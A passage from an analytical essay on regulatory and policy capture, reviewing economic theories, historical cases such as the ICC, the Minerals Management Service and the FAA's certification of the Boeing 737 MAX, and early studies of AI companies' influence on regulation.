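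Those totals roughly match the American limits on oil imports discussed in George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation*, the 1971 article that made capture a subject for economists. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. An industry may want four things from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. It will usually prefer limits on competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. In return, the industry gives a political party votes and resources.

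Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking freight from the railways. States allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, where rail journeys were longer and so less exposed to road competition, and where the roads were better. For four-wheeled lorries, these three factors explained about half of the variation in limits between states. The result is consistent with rival interests shaping the limits, but a government that cared only about the public would also allow heavier lorries on better roads. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, gave weaker results, as Stigler acknowledged.

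Stigler's method of inference has held up less well than his theory. He held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", so whoever gained from a rule was probably its intended beneficiary. Carpenter and Moss cite economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income. A search for winners will therefore always find some, whatever legislators intended.

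The theory also needed to explain why industries don't get everything they want. Stigler had noticed that politics tends to favour small firms. In 1959 the smallest oil refiners received import quotas worth 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8%. Sam Peltzman made such compromises the centre of a more general model in 1976, in which politicians want support from several groups at once. If an industry would like to charge $10 and competition would bring the price down to $6, a politician raises the price from $6 only until the next increase would lose more support among customers than it wins from producers. The price might settle at $8, in which case the industry benefits without fully controlling the regulator.

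In 1991 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole shifted attention from votes to information. In their model, a legislature pays a firm for a service without knowing the firm's costs, and relies on an agency to find them out. Suppose the service costs the firm either $60 million or $100 million. If the agency reports that it couldn't tell, the legislature must offer $100 million to be sure of getting the service, and a firm with low costs keeps $40 million. That firm would therefore pay the agency's officials up to $40 million to hide what they found. The legislature can reward the agency for reporting the firm's costs. It can also pay the firm closer to its actual costs, which leaves the firm less to gain from hiding them but also less reason to cut them. In this model, a company has more influence when it knows more that the legislature doesn't, and frontier AI companies know far more about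 their unreleased models than any legislator does.

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, which a journal published in 1994, treated policy as something like an auction. Each organised group tells the government how much it will contribute for each possible policy, and the government then chooses the policy that maximises

G = C + aW

where C is the total of contributions, W is the welfare of the whole population, and a is the weight that the government puts on welfare compared with contributions. Suppose a rule would raise an industry's profits by $10 million and cost everyone else $13 million, so that W falls by $3 million. If a is 1, the government will adopt the rule for any contribution above $3 million, and the industry can pay that and still come out well ahead. If a is 4, the price rises to $12 million, which is more than the rule is worth to the industry. The customers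 could also stop the rule at the lower weight by offering a contribution of their own, since they have $13 million at stake, but Olson's argument explains why they probably won't organise to do it.

When economists fitted this model to 1983 data on American trade protection, the estimated weight on welfare was many times the weight on contributions. Either politicians cared a lot about the public, or industries were rewarding them in ways that contribution records miss. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake is hard to fit into the model because it would count partly as welfare and partly as a contribution. The shares would add to the public's wealth, and the politicians who obtained them could take the credit.

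### The channels of influence

A company can influence an agency indirectly by contributing to the campaign of a legislator, who then presses the agency through an oversight committee. An agency may also depend on fees from the firms it supervises. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, as apparently competing for fee-paying banks by promising lax regulation. Companies can also threaten a lawsuit or a political campaign, which may deter an official who would like to serve the public.

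Companies can also reward officials later by hiring them. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason not to offend possible employers. But companies also hire people who know strict rules well, and an official can build a reputation for such expertise by enforcing them, so a move through this "revolving door" is weak evidence of capture on its own. Stigler suspected a similar arrangement among legislators. A company would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor, but it can pay legal fees to the firm of one who is a lawyer, and Stigler conjectured that this is why so many legislators are lawyers.

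A company can also influence officials through the information they rely on. Agencies often depend on the companies they regulate for technical facts and may lack the staff to check those facts. American agencies must also consider every submission on a proposed rule, so an industry can overwhelm them with complicated material that only its own experts have time to read. The officials may be entirely honest in both cases.

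Kwak focuses on shared outlook, or "cultural capture". Officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Psychologists and economists have found such effects even when the groups or the status mean very little. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were in effect random.

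Bank regulators in Washington had many opportunities to identify with bankers. Before 2010, no federal agency's main job was to protect financial customers, so few people joined a bank regulator to do that. When staff setting up a new consumer agency visited a large bank that year, an executive introduced himself to someone he assumed was one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." By contrast, people who join the Environmental Protection Agency usually want to protect the environment, and observers often cite it as an agency that the industries it regulates have failed to capture.

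Laboratory games are very different from writing regulations, but some evidence comes from real financial supervisors. They performed their tasks worse when they identified with the financial sector, though a strong professional identity reduced the effect. Kwak concedes that proving a shared outlook decided a policy will usually be impossible, because officials always have other reasons for their beliefs. He still thinks governments should guard against this influence, since rules that stop only bribery leave companies free to use every other form of influence.

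### Bribery, lobbying, incompetence and agreement

A bribe buys a particular decision and is a crime even if the decision is good. Repeated bribes can be a means of capture, but an industry can also capture an agency without breaking the law. Someone alleging capture therefore has to look at years of decisions, rather than look for a payment as a prosecutor would in a bribery case.

Lobbying can fail to influence officials. Coglianese points out that anyone can observe lobbying, but measuring its influence means estimating what officials would have done without it. Suppose an industry persuades a regulator to replace a draft rule costing tens of billions of dollars with one costing a few billion. The industry is better off than under the draft, although it still pays far more than it would with no rule. The public may be better off too, if the draft's costs far exceeded its benefits.

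A banking crisis or an oil spill doesn't prove capture, though people tend to infer it, because agencies also fail when their staff are lazy, short-sighted or out of their depth. Kwak adds that a bad outcome doesn't even prove that the policy was bad, since a sensible policy can fail.

Honest agreement between regulator and industry is harder to rule out. In the 1990s a customer sued Citibank over credit card late fees. While the case was pending, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which would exempt them from the customer's state law. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and the bank won. Kwak, a critic of the banks, describes the regulator's action as part of a long campaign to free them from state rules, but he allows that the officials may simply have believed the statute meant this.

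### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss think scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. They compare a typical accusation to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The police should talk to the son, but no court should convict him on that. To establish capture, they want an accuser to

- give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong;
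- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted with the intent of moving it, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

An account of the public interest such as "regulation should benefit society" fails because no evidence could count against it. "The agency should inspect every mine once a year, as the law requires" is specific enough to test. Most accusations fail to prove the industry's action and intent, because companies rarely leave a record of working against the public. Accusers instead offer a motive, which every regulated company has.

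Carpenter and Moss accept that their demanding standard will miss some real capture. They think the old federal regulation of airline competition comes closest to meeting it, but that even there proof of the industry's role remains elusive. Since one of the best-known examples doesn't clearly pass, failing to meet the standard doesn't show that an agency is free of capture. The standard also excludes much of what Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials may faithfully serve an industry after absorbing its outlook over years of meetings, but Carpenter and Moss don't count this as capture unless the companies set out to bring it about. Their standard seems right for accusing a particular company or agency, but a legislature doesn't need to prove such a case before deciding whether to restrict the revolving door.

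Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a regulation would bring the public a net benefit of $100 million a year if the industry had no influence on it. If influence reduces the benefit to $60 million, the capture is weak, because the public is still better off with the regulation. If influence turns the benefit into a $10 million loss, the capture is strong, and the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. The degree of capture depends on the effect on the public, so even a regulator who cared only about the industry could produce weak capture if the public still benefited overall.

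Stigler and many of his followers treated capture as a reason to deregulate. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that the largest technology companies are likely to shape any special rules for new technology, and that general law can handle most of the problems. That risk is real, but an industry can also use its influence to remove rules that the public needs. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture" and think it accounts for most complaints about capture in recent decades. When capture takes this form, deregulation would give the industry what it wanted.

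### Two invented cases

Suppose a government requires developers of powerful AI models to pay for an independent security audit, at $10 million a year each. The largest companies lobbied for the rule and hardly notice the cost, but it drives two small competitors out of business. The audits also prevent thefts of dangerous models that would have cost the public an average of $2 billion a year. The rule costs $500 million, including the harm from weaker competition, so the public gains $1.5 billion. The companies wanted the rule for selfish reasons and got it, but this is not capture, because policy did not move away from the public interest. Real rules are often mixed in this way. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later observed that large firms could afford drug-safety requirements and the American bank reforms of 2010 more easily than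 small ones could, even where such rules do good on balance.

Now suppose the companies persuade the regulator to audit small, nearly harmless models as well. The extension prevents $50 million of harm and costs $300 million, so the public's gain drops to $1.25 billion. If the regulator had planned to leave those models out, and the companies' messages show that they wanted to burden their competitors, there is a good case that they bent this rule. If they did the same to one rule after another, that would be weak capture. The sensible remedy would be to drop the extension and keep the original audits.

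In the other case, enforcement weakens while the rules stay the same. A law requires an agency to investigate serious AI accidents. In the first two years, the agency receives 25 reports and investigates 20 of them. The largest companies then set up a joint working group with the agency and hire the agency's head of enforcement. Over the next two years, they send in 30 reports, and the agency investigates three. It announces no new policy, and the public sees only fewer investigations.

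The statute sets out the public interest here, and the fall from 80% to 10% is a large shift away from it. The cause could still be innocent. The newer accidents may have been milder, or the agency may have lost staff. But a staff shortage is a poor explanation if the agency still investigates 80% of similar reports from companies outside the working group. Proof of intent might come from an email in which an executive recommends the group as a way to keep accidents away from the enforcement office. Officials may have had a good reason for any one decision not to investigate, and only someone who can see the reports that nobody followed up can detect the pattern. Outsiders could not run this comparison on the American release controls of 2026, because the government kept the details secret.

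### The dispute over the public interest

Many critics doubt that anyone can measure a departure from the public interest when people disagree about what it is. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in 2024 and heard 14 different goals for regulation, including innovation, privacy and national competitiveness. A weak rule might undermine one of these goals and serve another. The financial deregulation that preceded the 2008 crisis also had respectable defenders, who expected freer markets to make credit cheaper and easier to get. On this view, an accusation of capture is often just a policy disagreement.

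In ProMarket, Carpenter answers this by taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. The accuser then has to establish only what the law required the agency to do, not what would be best for society. This works well for the invented accident investigator. It works less well if the industry helped to write the statute, because an agency could then serve the industry by following the law exactly. Many statutes are also vague enough to permit almost anything.

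A second reply, which doesn't depend on statutes, is that people can disagree about the best policy and still agree that some policies are worse than others. Harm prevention came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, so almost any of the experts would find it hard to defend a decision that made accidents more likely and brought no gain in innovation, privacy or anything else. Kwak gives an example from the financial crisis, when a regulator let the bank IndyMac backdate an injection of capital so that it looked healthier than it was. That decision wasn't in the public interest on any plausible account. An accuser can therefore test a decision against several rival accounts of the public interest and allege capture only when it fails all of them. This would leave out many cases in which the goals conflict, but the critics are right that the accusation would prove little in those cases.

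For frontier AI companies, Carpenter's standard is easier to apply in Europe than in the United States. Someone who suspected the European Commission of being too lenient with a company could compare the Commission's decisions with the duties in the AI Act. The American release controls rest on an executive order and an unpublished framework, so an accuser would first have to define what the controls should achieve and defend that definition against people who want something else.

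## How regulated industries gained influence over their agencies

Capture is easier to look for in older agencies than in the American AI controls, because the older agencies left decades of decisions and investigators later obtained some of their internal emails. Industries gained influence over four older agencies that critics often cite as proof that industries take over their regulators. But weak laws, small budgets and mistakes also explain some of what went wrong, and one of the four agencies was fighting the companies that had supposedly captured it.

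### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to stop railways from abusing their monopolies. Farmers and commercial shippers, who had suffered from high and discriminatory rates, were the main force behind the law. In 1892, Richard Olney advised Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy railway, to leave the commission alone. Olney predicted that it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people" (quoted in Huntington, 1952, *The Marasmus of the ICC*).

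Olney looked wrong for a quarter of a century. The courts hampered the commission at first, but in 1906 Congress gave it power to set maximum rates, and from 1911 to 1917 it refused most of what the railways asked for. It kept doing so even when wholesale prices began to rise sharply in 1916.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argues that the Interstate Commerce Commission turned to the railways for support in the years after the First World War, as it was losing its earlier allies. An agency needs allies to protect its powers and budget. Shippers paid less attention once the worst abuses had stopped, farmers lost political influence as people moved to the cities, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little interest in restricting business.

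The railways were loyal allies of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). In 1950 President Truman sent Congress nearly identical plans to reorganise several commissions. Railway witnesses and their associates dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13. Five days later it let similar plans for two other commissions stand.

Huntington argues that the commission rewarded this support with favourable decisions. In the late 1920s it kept freight rates at about 165% of their 1913 level, while wholesale prices had fallen back to about 140%. By 1945 rates stood at 173.8% and prices at 151.6%, so rates were about 15% higher than if they had moved with prices. The commission also rarely helped to enforce competition law. Between 1935 and 1948 the Department of Justice brought eleven major antitrust cases against carriers that the commission regulated. Only one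 began with information from the commission, and it was against a group of road hauliers.

The gap between rates and prices is weaker evidence than it looks. Wholesale prices are a poor measure of what it costs to run a railway. More importantly, Congress had ordered the commission in 1920 to set rates that would give the industry as a whole a "fair return" on its capital, so when traffic collapsed in the Depression, a commission that obeyed this law might well have kept rates up. In 1927 the commission did order a cut for Californian fruit growers, following a resolution of Congress, but the Supreme Court overturned the order.

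The evidence of capture is stronger for lorry regulation. In 1932 the commission acknowledged that almost nobody wanted the government to protect shippers from high lorry charges. Demand for regulation came mainly from the railways, which wanted *minimum* charges so that lorries could not undercut them. The commission still endorsed regulation that year. Railway executives helped draft the bill, most hauliers and all the main farm organisations at first opposed it, and Congress passed it in 1935. This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, since the harm to shippers was foreseeable and the railways' role is on record. However, many officials of the 1930s sincerely believed that fierce competition was ruining transport, and Congress made the final decision. Much of this was therefore policy capture, in which the commission helped the industry obtain a law.

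Historians also disagree about whether the railways wanted the commission from the beginning. In *Railroads and Regulation, 1877-1916* (1965), Gabriel Kolko argued that they had encouraged federal regulation to solve their own economic problems. Competition kept breaking their price agreements, and a federal agency might hold rates steady. Some railway leaders did support regulation early, including Chauncey Depew and William Vanderbilt of the New York Central, according to the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*.

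Few specialists accept Kolko's full argument. The free-market blog MasterResource quotes the railway historian Maury Klein as saying that other scholars had "pretty thoroughly demolished" it. One objection, set out on Econlib, is that Kolko treated all commissions alike. A railway might welcome a body that could only publish complaints and still fight one that could set its rates. The refusals of 1911 to 1917 are also hard to explain if the railways had controlled the commission from the start, and they fit Huntington's later date better.

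Huntington wanted to abolish the commission and move its regulatory work to the Department of Commerce, and he defended the proposal against critics the following year in *The ICC Re-examined*. Congress acted much later, removing most controls on rail and road haulage in 1980 and closing the commission at the end of 1995.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service collected the government's share of the income from oil and gas on federal land and in federal waters, leased seabed to drillers, and enforced safety rules on their rigs. Brian told Congress in *Examination of The Department of the Interior's Oversight of Offshore Oil Drilling* that the Interior Department created the agency in 1982 because an earlier one had done a poor job of collecting royalties. In 2007 it collected more than $9 billion, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

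The oil companies' influence became a scandal in September 2008, when Interior's inspector general reported on an office near Denver that took oil from companies in place of cash royalties and sold it. The Washington Times (2008) reported that 19 of the office's staff, almost a third, had accepted gifts from the industry between 2002 and 2006. The director of the programme had received $30,000 for promoting a private consulting firm to oil companies, according to *New Investigative Reports Show Government's Ethical and Management Failures*, from Nancy Pelosi's office. The Department of Justice declined to prosecute. Interior disciplined several employees and later closed the programme.

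A second report, in May 2010, covered a district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Between 2000 and 2008, staff there accepted lunches and tickets to sporting events from oil and gas producers, according to the Interior Department press release *Salazar* (2010). One inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with it.

By then the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico had blown out. The accident on 20 April 2010 killed 11 men, sank the Deepwater Horizon rig and spilled nearly five million barrels of oil. Its connection with the gifts is weak, though people naturally linked the two. The Denver office sold oil and did not inspect rigs. The Lake Charles inspectors did inspect rigs, but a different district office was responsible for Macondo.

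The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Obama, traced the immediate causes of the spill to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also found that the agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" that conflicted with its duty to keep drilling safe, as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports. The commission's co-chairman, Bob Graham, said three former directors of the agency had told it that revenue consistently came before safety, according to E&E News' *Spill panel releases offshore drilling recommendations* (2011). Graham overstated the agency's revenue when he called it the government's second-largest source after income tax, since its $9 billion was less than 1% of federal revenue in 2007. But his claim suggests how important the money seemed to the people around the agency.

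This revenue motive could produce lenient regulation without any action by the oil companies, because an official who wants to maximise royalties will be reluctant to stop a well from producing. The agency's funding also stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS, an American consortium of Arctic researchers, and its staff lacked the expertise to question the companies' engineers. The law allowed the agency only 30 days to decide on a company's exploration plan.

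The commission described how oil companies, and sometimes the agency's own political appointees, had delayed or blocked stronger safety regulation for years. This obstruction suggests weak capture of safety policy, and it is much better evidence of capture than the gifts, which show corruption in two offices. Neither establishes that capture caused the Macondo blowout, because an agency with the same budget and revenue targets might have missed the danger even if the industry had never lobbied it.

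Interior Secretary Ken Salazar renamed the agency in June 2010 and began dividing it. The commission's chairmen complained that the new divisions still reported to the same senior official, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. By October 2011 the department had separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner before anyone can sell it. It has never had enough engineers to check each part itself, and for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the checking to employees of the manufacturers. Other countries do the same, because the people who design a system usually understand it best.

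The FAA used to appoint the Boeing employees who acted as its representatives individually and deal with them directly. A new programme, fully introduced in 2009, let Boeing choose and manage them. An FAA office of roughly 45 people, including 24 engineers, oversaw Boeing's approximately 1,500 representatives. The representatives now communicated with the FAA through Boeing managers, which spared the agency many routine questions but also meant it heard less about the representatives' doubts.

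The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the FAA delegated most of the plane's certification tasks to Boeing. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus and wanted the MAX to need little extra pilot training. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks to the company, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, the agency had delegated 79 of 91, almost nine-tenths.

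One new feature was MCAS, software that relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more training. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA approved the plan. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a result the pilot judged "catastrophic". Four such representatives knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

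In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Hours later the company asked the FAA for permission to remove references to the system from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, attributed the FAA's poor oversight to "regulatory capture". Some of their evidence supports this. FAA managers overruled their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another Boeing plane, the 787. When an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the 787's lithium batteries in steel, managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided against it. The FAA required a steel enclosure only after battery incidents on two planes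 in January 2013. In an internal FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the staff surveyed across the wider safety organisation replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

The report's account of MCAS suggests deception more than capture. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about the system, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Boeing would not have needed to hide MCAS from a regulator that would approve whatever it wanted. The officials who approved the manual were badly informed, and nothing in the report suggests that they knew of the danger and favoured Boeing anyway.

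The law was weak as well. Boeing's representatives often had no duty to pass on what they knew, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters, according to Good Morning America. Congress had also pressed the FAA in 2012 to make certification more efficient, and the agency responded partly by delegating more. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's representatives, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", but it came from their employer in a system that Congress had authorised.

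The best evidence of capture is that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers on more than one aircraft. The case would be stronger with evidence of their motives, since a manager can overrule an engineer for honest reasons. Deception, thin staffing and poor communication between FAA offices contributed at least as much as capture did to the failure to catch the problems with MCAS.

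The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA a direct say in which company employees may act as its representatives, and banned companies from interfering with them. Congress still allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers.

### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and their regulator

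Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from banks, which gives the banks money for more loans. Congress created both companies, and private shareholders owned them before the 2008 crisis. By law, the government did not guarantee their debts. Investors assumed it would rescue the companies anyway, so they lent to them at low interest rates.

This implied guarantee let the two companies borrow at lower interest rates than their risks justified. On $1 trillion of debt, a rate 0.4 percentage points lower would save $4 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1996 that the companies had received a subsidy of about $6.5 billion the year before, of which they passed about $4.4 billion on to home buyers and kept $2.1 billion. Strict regulation threatened that income because a company that must hold more capital can borrow less against each dollar its owners put in.

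In 1992, after heavy lobbying by Fannie Mae, Congress created a small regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight. The law required the two companies to hold capital equal to only 2.5% of the assets they owned and 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed for others. The companies paid for the regulator, but Congress had to approve its budget each year, which it did not do for bank regulators. Armando Falcon, who ran the office from 1999 to 2005, later said that it had been almost designed to fail.

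Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported spending more than $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to study the crash. Their employees and political committees gave another $15 million to federal campaigns. Fannie Mae also opened local offices around the country, where members of Congress could appear at announcements of new housing. In 1996 it gave its charitable foundation about $350 million in shares. The foundation's grants paid for real housing work, but they also created a network of local groups with a reason to defend the company, and legislators would find these groups harder to ignore than a bank's lobbyist.

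In 2003 the regulator began a special examination of Fannie Mae's accounts. Its final report, in 2006, found that executives had manipulated earnings, which increased their bonuses. It also found that they had lobbied Congress to investigate the regulator and to cut its funding until its director was replaced. Fannie Mae paid a $400 million penalty.

The evidence of intent is stronger here than in the other three cases. But Fannie Mae attacked the office because it was investigating the company, and the office's findings had already forced out the chief executive in 2004. A captured regulator would have been unlikely to do that. The companies succeeded mainly in Congress, which kept the law weak and the office's budget vulnerable for 16 years, so this too is mostly policy capture.

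Mistaken forecasts also contributed to the collapse. By the end of 2007 the companies held only about $1 of capital for every $75 of mortgages they owned or guaranteed, but their managers, private investors and most officials had also failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. In March 2008 the regulator allowed the companies to hold less spare capital so that they could buy more mortgages while other lenders were retreating. The companies welcomed this, but the government also wanted it, to support the housing market.

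In July 2008, Congress replaced the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, with a stronger regulator. The government took control of both companies that September and eventually put in about $190 billion. The companies have since paid the government more than that in dividends. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that they contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause.

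### How the airlines lost their protection

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled domestic business and approved none. The board did not control airlines that flew only within California, and they charged roughly half as much as the regulated airlines for trips of similar length. Carpenter and Moss consider this regime the closest to proven capture.

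Capture can end, as it did at the Civil Aeronautics Board. In 1975, Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that drew wide attention to the lower fares on flights within California, which the board did not regulate, and President Ford proposed deregulation. President Carter then appointed Alfred Kahn, a pro-competition economist, to run the board, and Kahn began allowing discount fares and new routes before Congress changed the law. United Airlines supported reform, but most large airlines and the unions fought it. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act by large majorities in October 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

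Sam Peltzman later offered an explanation for deregulation that keeps much of the economic theory intact. Because the board stopped airlines from competing on price, they competed by adding flights and improving service until much of the extra profit was gone. By the 1970s they had less to defend. That may explain why their resistance failed, but most of them did resist, and they lost to politicians who thought voters angry about inflation would reward cheaper fares. Anyone could compare a regulated fare with an unregulated one, which greatly helped the case for deregulation.

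### Which conditions apply to AI

Dependence on company expertise was most obvious at the FAA and the Minerals Management Service, where a few officials dealt with large teams of engineers who knew the product far better. Regulators of frontier AI companies also need the companies' cooperation to examine unreleased models, and Anthropic has promised the US government early access, staff and computing power. Such help may be necessary, as delegation was in aviation, but officials who depend on it will find it harder to tell when a company has left something out. Independent evaluators can reduce this problem if companies give them access, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows.

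Mixed missions are even more common. Congress told the railway commission to secure the railways' income, the oil agency had to promote drilling, and the government wanted Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support housing. The American order of June 2026 likewise promotes both AI innovation and security, and the Commerce Department both encourages American exports and restricts them. The European Commission also wants a strong AI industry, but most of the companies it would restrain are American, so it has less reason than Washington to be lenient with them.

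Direct revenue was a central motive only at the oil agency. The US government collects no comparable income from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, though OpenAI's proposed 5% stake would change that. However, the government has already asked for a share of chip sales that it has the power to forbid.

Public attention and competition between AI companies currently work against capture. The railways gained influence over their commission as farmers and shippers lost interest, whereas anger about AI was still growing in 2026. Boeing has no American rival in large airliners, but several AI companies compete closely and can complain if one gets special treatment. Rivals can still unite against newcomers, as the airlines did for decades.

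## Policy capture: influence over which AI rules are written

Boeing and the railways gained from changes in how officials applied existing laws. Frontier AI companies face fewer such laws, at least in the United States, where the release controls of 2026 rest on an executive order. A company that wants to avoid strict rules, or to get rules that suit it, may therefore gain more from influencing the people who are still deciding what the rules will be.

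Policy capture occurs when an industry lastingly shifts decisions about which laws and rules exist away from the public interest and towards its own. Suppose a yearly safety inspection would benefit the public. Under policy capture, the legislature either never requires the inspection or exempts the industry's products from it. If the industry has instead captured the agency that enforces the law, the inspection is required but inspectors rarely turn up.

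Policy capture is harder to detect than regulatory capture. An investigator can compare what an agency did with what its statute told it to do, but there is no such standard for a bill that dies in committee. Most bills in any Congress also fail, whether or not an industry opposes them. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the Washington watchdog POGO, reports that members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills relating to AI.

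Some writers use "regulatory capture" for both stages. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which Dickinson quotes, covers the influence of special interests on "state intervention in any of its forms". But the two stages call for different safeguards. Limits on officials taking industry jobs may protect an agency, but they do little to stop a company from funding a campaign against a legislator.

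### Expert opinion in 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted the earliest systematic study of industry influence on AI policy, holding 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in American universities, think tanks and government. The interviewer asked them what AI companies wanted from policy, then showed them a table of ways an industry can influence officials and asked which mattered most.

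Agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. For example, a developer might persuade legislators to focus on how hospitals and banks use AI models, so that nobody discusses rules for the developers. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with legislators, came up in 13 interviews. Wei and colleagues also counted ten mentions of influence over academic research and nine of companies controlling what information officials receive.

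Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about the future, and mainly about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors. One of these thought that developers had no reason to do so because they had not yet built a successful business from their models. OpenAI's valuation suggests that this reason no longer holds. Another argued that when a single training run costs a billion dollars, compliance costs are unlikely to be what keeps newcomers out. That still seems right for companies trying to build the largest models, but not for smaller developers.

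These are outsiders' opinions about the companies, as the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Seeing the table may also have reminded the experts of methods they would not have thought of themselves. The ranking is now partly out of date. Only four experts pointed to donations and gifts, but that was 18 months before the first large AI election committee was formed.

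### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed methods of influence and tried to count instances of them. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, political contributions, sponsoring research and ignoring existing law. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles: 25 that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

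Two people read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. They marked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for 35. After discussing every disagreement, they agreed on 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate, and breaches or questionable readings of existing law. About half the articles also contained an argument against regulation, most often that it stifles innovation.

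The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the private forum but in 3% of the Reuters reports. The two sets cover different months, but a change in the amount of lobbying presumably does not explain the whole gap. People who study corporate influence share articles about lobbying, while a news agency covering a summit mostly reports what people say there. The counts also miss private meetings that no journalist hears about, however much those meetings change a bill.

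The list is also broader than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking copyright law, but it has not changed the law, and neither has a chief executive who exaggerates what a product can do. Such conduct could be part of a campaign to change policy, but Birhane and colleagues would have to connect it to a decision by officials. They acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, although they also call on policymakers to treat it as an emergency.

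Coding news articles can establish that a method of influence is in use, provided the report is accurate, and can track which arguments companies and ministers repeat in public. For instance, the researchers found eight articles in which officials adopted the industry's language about competitiveness. But an article will read the same whether an official repeats that language because the industry supplied it or because slow growth is a real problem.

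### Evidence in public comments

Agencies leave better records than summits do, because they usually publish the comments they receive on proposed rules. If companies overwhelm officials with technical material, those comments should contain evidence of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) tested part of that idea on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

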